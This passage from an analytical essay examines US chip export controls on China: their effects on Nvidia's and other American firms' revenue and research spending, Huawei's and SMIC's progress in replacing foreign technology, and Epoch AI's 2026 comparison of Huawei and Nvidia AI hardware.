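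He offers four possible reasons. The 2022 controls covered the chips and machines used for AI data centres, so the affected companies were also those with the fastest-growing market. Governments were giving large subsidies at the time, for example through the US CHIPS Act. The companies still worked with the most advanced customers and suppliers outside China, and most had market positions strong enough to protect their research budgets from a fall in sales.

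The first of these makes the 2022 comparison nearly useless for judging the controls. Washington restricted AI chips because they had become so valuable, and the same value drove up their makers' sales and research. The unaffected companies mostly sold other things, so their spending doesn't indicate what Nvidia would have spent if it had kept its Chinese customers. The 2019 comparison is fairer and is the better evidence against Ernst. But a company that had shrunk badly since 2019 might have dropped out of the index by 2024 and so be missing from the sample. The index also includes companies from allied countries, some of which could sell to China what their American competitors could not. BCG also expected the process to take longer than two years. Finally, managers have reason to sound confident about their research when they talk to investors.

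The two studies are compatible, because a company can earn 8.6 per cent less revenue than it otherwise would and still spend more on research every year if its market is growing or it spends less on staff. Schumacher warns against treating his results as a reason to expand the controls.

### Nvidia and the rest of the industry

Nvidia's accounts show the effect of AI demand most clearly. edgar.tools' *Segment Information*, a table from the company's annual report, divides revenue by where customers are headquartered, so its figure for China includes chips that Chinese companies bought for data centres abroad.

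| Financial year ending | Total revenue | Revenue from Chinese customers | Chinese share | Research and development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | $60.9 billion | $12.3 billion | 20% | $8.7 billion |
| January 2025 | $130.5 billion | $25.0 billion | 19% | $12.9 billion |
| January 2026 | $215.9 billion | $19.7 billion | 9% | $18.5 billion |

In the last of these years, Nvidia lost more than $5 billion in Chinese revenue and raised research spending by more than $5 billion. Its research spending has kept rising, reaching $6.3 billion in the three months to April 2026, up from $4.0 billion a year earlier. Its revenue in the quarter to October was $115.8 billion, double the figure a year earlier. Nvidia expects $130 billion in the current quarter, with no revenue from China, as Wraight (2026) reports in *Nvidia sales more than double to $115.8bn as Kress guides to $130bn*.

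Nvidia returned $28.1 billion to shareholders in the October quarter through dividends and share repurchases, one and a half times what it spent on research in the whole of the previous financial year. It could pay for more research without revenue from China, so BCG's mechanism does not describe a company in its position.

It is harder to say whether Nvidia lost any revenue overall. When it can sell every chip that TSMC makes for it, a chip that a Chinese company cannot buy goes to another customer. But Nvidia had designed the H20 for China, and when the US government began requiring licences for it in April 2025, Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion, largely for stock it could not sell elsewhere. If Chinese customers had kept their 19 per cent share in the year to January 2026, they would have spent about $27 billion more than they did. That probably overstates the loss, since Nvidia could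 not have made that many extra chips without taking capacity from other customers. At Nvidia's ratio of research to revenue, even $27 billion corresponds to only about $2.3 billion in research.

Other American companies did not have the same gains to offset lost sales. The US industry's annual revenue grew by $92 billion between 2018 and 2024, from $226 billion to $318 billion, while Nvidia's grew by almost $120 billion over roughly the same period. The figures are not strictly comparable, because Nvidia also sells networking equipment and complete systems, but they suggest that the rest of the industry grew little. Makers of chipmaking equipment did fairly well in the first year of the 2022 controls by selling China older machines that the rules did not cover. According to figures cited in CSIS's commentary, US exports of such equipment to China fell only from $6.4 billion in 2022 to $5.9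 billion in 2023. Suppliers of phone and radio chips had no similar alternative. Qorvo's sales to Huawei dropped from 13 per cent of its revenue in 2019 to 5 per cent in 2021, after which it stopped reporting significant sales to the company. Demand for AI chips did not replace that income or fund Qorvo's research.

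## Whether the controls sped up Chinese substitution and changed the AI hardware race

Supporters of the controls can accept that American companies lost sales and still think the policy worthwhile. They judge it by how much computing power China has for training and running AI models, because they believe AI progress depends on computing power.

### The case for the controls

Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy at the State Department and the National Security Council, made this case to Schneider in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* in autumn 2025. A country can make up for weak chips by connecting more of them, so he multiplies the number of chips by their performance. China has to raise both without the best chipmaking equipment. McGuire grants that Chinese industry is very good at replacing foreign technology, but he considers chips the hardest case because the machines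 China cannot buy are the most complicated ever built. Schneider added that China's solar and electric car companies overtook Western rivals that had invested little, whereas investors around the world are funding Nvidia's and TSMC's expansion.

McGuire asked how many AI chips Huawei would need to match Nvidia in 2027. He expected Nvidia to make 7 to 8 million, each with 26 times the performance of Huawei's, so Huawei would need about 200 million. He assumed 30 per cent of Huawei's chips work when they leave the foundry, 75 per cent of those survive packaging, and half of the factory capacity goes to AI chips instead of phone processors and other products. On those assumptions, Huawei would need 11 million wafers a year, about two-thirds of TSMC's output. The three percentages are guesses, and the factor of 26 now looks high. Epoch AI puts next year's ratio at about 17.5, which would reduce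 the 200 million to about 130 million. That is still nearly 90 times the 1.5 million chips Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

On this view, a delay is valuable even if China eventually catches up. McGuire argues that leading AI models need more compute each year and that this need is growing faster than China can expand production. In *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, Georgetown University researcher Bresnick (2026) calls the controls a delaying tactic that gives the Pentagon time. He draws on a study of thousands of Chinese military procurement documents, which include requests for AI to combine sensor data, find targets and help commanders decide. DeepSeek's models, which the company trains on American chips, appear repeatedly in the documents. Bresnick concedes that some military uses, such as recognising objects in images, do not need advanced chips.

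CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* also measures success in compute but is less confident about the near term. It projected that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million. China's total was probably too high. It included 1.9 million Huawei chips over two years, but Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made only 800,000 in 2025. It also assumed deliveries of Nvidia's H20 that Washington interrupted in April 2025. The paper argues that national totals are not decisive, because China only has to gather enough chips for one laboratory to keep up. According to the paper, China could already match the largest American training cluster of the time, about 100,000 chips, and the controls would become a serious obstacle only if a single model needs millions of chips by 2030.

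### What Huawei and SMIC have replaced

According to CSIS, only Apple and Huawei sold phones with 7-nanometre processors in late 2018, and TSMC made the chips for both. Huawei then lost TSMC as a supplier. Balbontin reports that HiSilicon's share of the world market for phone processors fell from 16 per cent in mid-2020 to zero two years later, and had recovered to only 4 per cent by early 2025.

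Huawei made more progress with software and simpler components. Three months after the Entity List decision, it released its own operating system, HarmonyOS, which now runs on over a billion devices. The company says that by 2023 it had replaced more than 13,000 components and redesigned over 4,000 circuit boards. According to CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*, Huawei's Pura 70 phones contain 33 components from China and five from abroad. These counts treat a simple component and a processor alike, so they are a poor measure of progress on the hardest parts. HarmonyOS had a head start because Huawei built it on open-source software. American chip design software is harder to replace because much of it relies on decades of unpublished know-how.

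The best evidence of substitution in advanced chips came in 2023, when Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone went on sale with a 7-nanometre processor from SMIC. According to CSIS's *Contextualizing the National Security Concerns over China’s Domestically Produced High-End Chip*, SMIC used older deep ultraviolet machines instead of extreme ultraviolet ones. The older machines cannot print such fine patterns in one exposure, so SMIC built up each pattern from several, which takes more machine time and ruins more chips. The commentary therefore predicted small volumes, and the US commerce secretary said she had seen no evidence of production at scale. Both underestimated SMIC. By 2025, McGuire said that Chinese factories were making over 50 million phone chips a year. Even so, Huawei took almost five years to return to the node it had used in 2018.

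Huawei's AI chips suffered a similar setback. McGuire says that in 2019 Huawei designed what was, on paper, the world's most powerful AI chip, had TSMC make it, and then made no AI chips until 2024. Its main chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, was only partly Chinese. Huawei had reportedly used shell companies to get TSMC to make 2 million dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculations. A teardown of the 910C also found memory from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix. Sales of the 910C therefore cannot count fully as substitution.

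The Ascend 950, which Huawei began mass-producing in early 2026, is better evidence of substitution. Epoch AI expects it to depend much more on SMIC's dies. Of the 1.5 million AI chips in Epoch AI's estimate for 2026, about 990,000 probably use Chinese memory, while the rest need stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory. Replacing the foreign parts reduced performance. The 950 has about half the total processing performance, the measure used in the US rules, of Nvidia's H100 from 2022, while Epoch AI's totals imply that the older 910C has about four-fifths.

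In 2026 Xu Zhijun, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, thanked the United States for making China's semiconductor industry grow. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei chairman thanks the US for export restrictions on chips* reports that, when asked in an interview about LogicFolding, Huawei's technique for stacking layers of circuits, he said the company would not have developed it without American pressure. But Huawei depends on the Chinese government's support, and it would gain if Washington concluded that the controls were useless. LogicFolding also will not appear in an Ascend chip before 2030. McGuire similarly complains about Nvidia, whose chief executive said China was "nanoseconds behind" while seeking permission to sell there.

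### How much of this the controls caused

China's government wanted to replace foreign chips well before 2018, as its 2014 and 2015 plans show. It published a national AI plan in 2017. Balbontin traces Huawei's own preparations to 2012, when a US congressional committee reported on its links to the Chinese military. Huawei more than tripled its research spending, adjusted for inflation, between 2013 and 2020. It released an operating system for simple connected devices in 2015, and its stocks of raw materials grew by 86 per cent between 2017 and 2018.

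This history weakens Balbontin's own claim that the controls made Huawei more innovative, because much of the work was under way before they began. But it doesn't show that Huawei would have dropped American technology without the controls. Huawei was preparing for American restrictions, so the threat of controls may have caused some of this early work. Although it had its own operating system in early 2019, the company described it as a backup for exceptional circumstances and was still selling phones with Google's Android.

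SMIC probably gained more from the controls themselves. While TSMC was available, Huawei had little reason to give its best designs to SMIC, which was several years behind. After 2020, Huawei, a large customer with excellent engineers, had no better foundry to use. Balbontin also reports that the central government and the city of Shenzhen provided about $30 billion in support for Huawei to buy two chip plants and build at least three more. Huawei probably would not have needed these plants if it could still have ordered from TSMC.

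Tom's Hardware puts Nvidia's share of the Chinese AI chip market at 95 per cent before the restrictions and cites a more recent figure of zero. Xu said in September that Ascend chips were outselling Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). But many companies would still prefer Nvidia, partly because their programmers know its software. The Chinese government has told data centre operators to buy more than half their chips from Chinese producers and is also limiting imports of the H200, so American controls no longer explain all of Huawei's orders.

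Bresnick concludes that strict controls would now do little to speed up China's efforts, because Beijing knows that Washington could cut off supplies at any time, even after a temporary relaxation. This is a good argument against expecting H200 sales to keep China dependent. It also supports Ernst's warning about trust, since the earlier restrictions are largely why China expects new ones.

A stronger test would compare Chinese buyers or products affected by the controls with similar ones that were not. The New York Fed study made this kind of comparison only for American suppliers. Those suppliers' loss of unlisted Chinese customers is consistent with buyers turning to Chinese chips, but some may have gone to Korean or Taiwanese suppliers. Chips at older nodes offer another rough comparison, since the controls affected them much less. Bresnick says Chinese companies are increasingly competitive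 in older chips too, which suggests that subsidies and a large home market can produce substitution without an embargo. But older chips are also easier to make, and fear of future controls may have helped their makers find customers.

The controls therefore probably increased demand for Chinese chips more than they increased the government's ambition to make them. Schneider quoted a similar argument by Youshu in 2020.

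### Why controls on chips and on equipment can have opposite effects

In *The End of Export Controls*, a CSIS commentary written after the news of Huawei's Chinese-made phone chip, Lewis argues that restrictions on American chips had sped up China's efforts to build its own industry, while restrictions on chipmaking equipment had set it back years. A ban on chip sales removes American competitors from the Chinese market, so their orders go to Chinese designers. A ban on equipment limits the number and quality of chips those designers can have made. Cutting Huawei off from TSMC had both effects, because it took away Huawei's means of production and gave SMIC a customer.

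Equipment is also easier to control than chips. Chipmaking machines are heavy, are made in small numbers and need specialists to install and maintain them. Chips are small and made by the million, so smugglers can hide them inside ordinary servers. *The Limits of Chip Export Controls* reports that three men set up a company, "Luxuriate Your Life", that bought $390 million worth of servers containing banned Nvidia chips and moved them to Malaysia.

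Lewis would sell China chips but not the means to make them. Whether this is sensible depends on what the controls are for. It would help keep China's chip industry weak, because Chinese designers would have to compete with better American products. But every chip sold would immediately add to China's compute, which McGuire and Bresnick want to limit. The H200 policy of January 2026 came fairly close to Lewis's proposal, but Beijing's import restrictions showed that the proposal depends on the Chinese government letting companies buy American chips, which the United States cannot force it to do.

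Equipment controls encourage substitution too. *Innovation under Pressure*, in *American Affairs*, describes domestic production of chipmaking equipment as Beijing's top industrial priority, and Bresnick reports that Chinese chip factories have been told to buy half their tools from domestic suppliers. The main difference is how long replacement takes. The CSIS compute paper cites reports that Huawei was aiming for volume production with its own extreme ultraviolet machines by 2027, but Epoch AI does not expect China to produce advanced lithography machines until after 2030.

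SMIC made its 7-nanometre chips with imported machines, so its progress does not show how a complete equipment ban would have worked. In 2023 SemiAnalysis' *China AI and Semiconductors Rise* noted that Chinese companies were still importing billions of dollars' worth of advanced equipment and described the American limits as too loose to stop them. Lewis's comparison of the two kinds of control is plausible, but it rests on a few years in which both were in force and had gaps.

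### Chinese and American AI hardware in late 2026

Epoch AI's September 2026 comparison of Huawei and Nvidia shows the gap most clearly. The production figures are median estimates for the whole year.

| | Huawei | Nvidia | Nvidia's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak speed with 4-bit numbers, trillion operations a second | 2,000 (Ascend 950) | 13,500 (B300) | 6.75 times |
| Memory bandwidth, terabytes a second | 4 (Ascend 950DT) | 8 (B300) | 2 times |
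| AI chips produced in 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million | 4 times |
| Their total compute, in H100 equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million | 26 times |

Huawei's share of the two companies' combined output is therefore small, even though its chip production has nearly doubled since 2025. Its compute output is at most 6 per cent of Nvidia's across Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges. In their summary of the comparison, *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect both Huawei's chips and its total output to remain around four years behind Nvidia's until 2030. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) reports that Huawei's next chip, the Ascend 960, will go on sale in 2027 and still trail Nvidia's best.

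Huawei's immediate bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and supply it with data. If Huawei had only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, its compute output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. After that, Huawei's weaker processors become the main limit.

Manufacturing yield, the share of chips that work, is the least certain part of the comparison because foundries rarely publish it. CSIS reported in 2023 that SMIC's could be as low as 15 per cent at 7 nanometres, and McGuire assumed yields of 10 and 30 per cent in 2025. The size of Huawei's dies provides indirect evidence. The 910C had two dies of about 665 square millimetres each, while those in the 950 measure about 400. Larger dies are more likely to contain a defect. If defects occur at random, yield falls exponentially with area, so a process that yields 15 per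 cent at 665 square millimetres would yield about 32 per cent at 400. Epoch AI thinks Huawei probably shrank the dies for this reason, which suggests that yields were still a problem.

Huawei does better on some other measures. If a 950DT costs $20,000 and a B300 $40,000, as Epoch AI assumes, the two offer the same memory bandwidth per dollar, and the B300 performs only 3.4 times as many calculations per dollar. Huawei also links 384 chips tightly in one system, compared with Nvidia's 72. But it cannot build many large systems without many chips, and its less mature software probably makes the gap wider in actual use than in the specifications.

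The defenders' forecasts were not entirely accurate either. McGuire thought the Commerce Department's estimate of 200,000 Huawei chips in 2025 was probably about right. Epoch AI's estimate is four times that, though many of those chips contained dies made by TSMC. He was right about the larger point, that Huawei would remain far behind in total compute.

These figures compare two companies, so they do not give national totals. Nvidia sells worldwide, including to Chinese companies, and both countries have other chip designers. The figures are a better measure of what China can make for itself than of what its AI developers can use.

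### SMIC's record and Ernst's forecasts

Ernst's April 2020 article in the South China Morning Post put SMIC more than three years behind in leading-edge process technology. That was true but rather generous to SMIC, since Khan and Flynn's *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips*, published the same month, described its small output of 14-nanometre chips as five years behind. In August 2024, Ezell's *How Innovative Is China in Semiconductors?* still put Chinese companies about five years behind in high-volume manufacturing of advanced processors.

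The gap between SMIC and TSMC has probably grown since 2020. SMIC's best process in mass production has 113 million transistors per square millimetre, half the density of the TSMC process Nvidia uses for its newest chips. Epoch AI places SMIC between the 7- and 5-nanometre classes, which TSMC reached in 2018 and 2020, so SMIC is roughly six to eight years behind. If it was five years behind in 2020, it has taken six years to make the progress TSMC made in three to five.

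Industry experts Ernst cited in June 2020 expected SMIC to close the gap in a decade. Epoch AI now expects SMIC to be unable to go beyond a 5-nanometre equivalent before 2030, when that technology will be ten years old. The experts' forecast looks wrong partly because of later restrictions on SMIC's own supplies. Ernst's prediction that the restrictions would slow China has been much more accurate, as has his expectation of "islands of technological excellence" alongside structural weaknesses. Huawei designs good processors and very large computing systems, but China still lacks the machines and memory to produce enough of them.

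### Why Chinese models are closer than Chinese chips

Chinese AI models are much closer to their American competitors than Chinese chips are to theirs. According to CSIS, DeepSeek's R1 model of January 2025 roughly matched advanced models from Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese companies still make frontier models and remain competitive with American companies.

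This does not mean that Chinese hardware is equally close, because many Chinese developers train their models on American chips. DeepSeek trained R1 on Nvidia chips, and Bresnick reports that ByteDance and Alibaba train models on advanced American chips in data centres outside China. Zhipu AI has released a model trained on Chinese chips, but most leading Chinese models are not yet made that way. Benchmark scores also do not show whether a company has enough computing power to run many experiments or serve hundreds of millions of users, because it can concentrate its chips on one training run.

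The controls were meant to slow Chinese AI as well as chipmaking, so the small gap in models is still awkward for their defenders. Either Chinese developers obtained enough foreign chips despite the controls, or they needed less compute to keep up than the defenders assumed. The CSIS compute paper predicted that China could keep pace for some years by concentrating its chips, but that this would stop working when a single model needed millions of them. The second part of that prediction remains untested.
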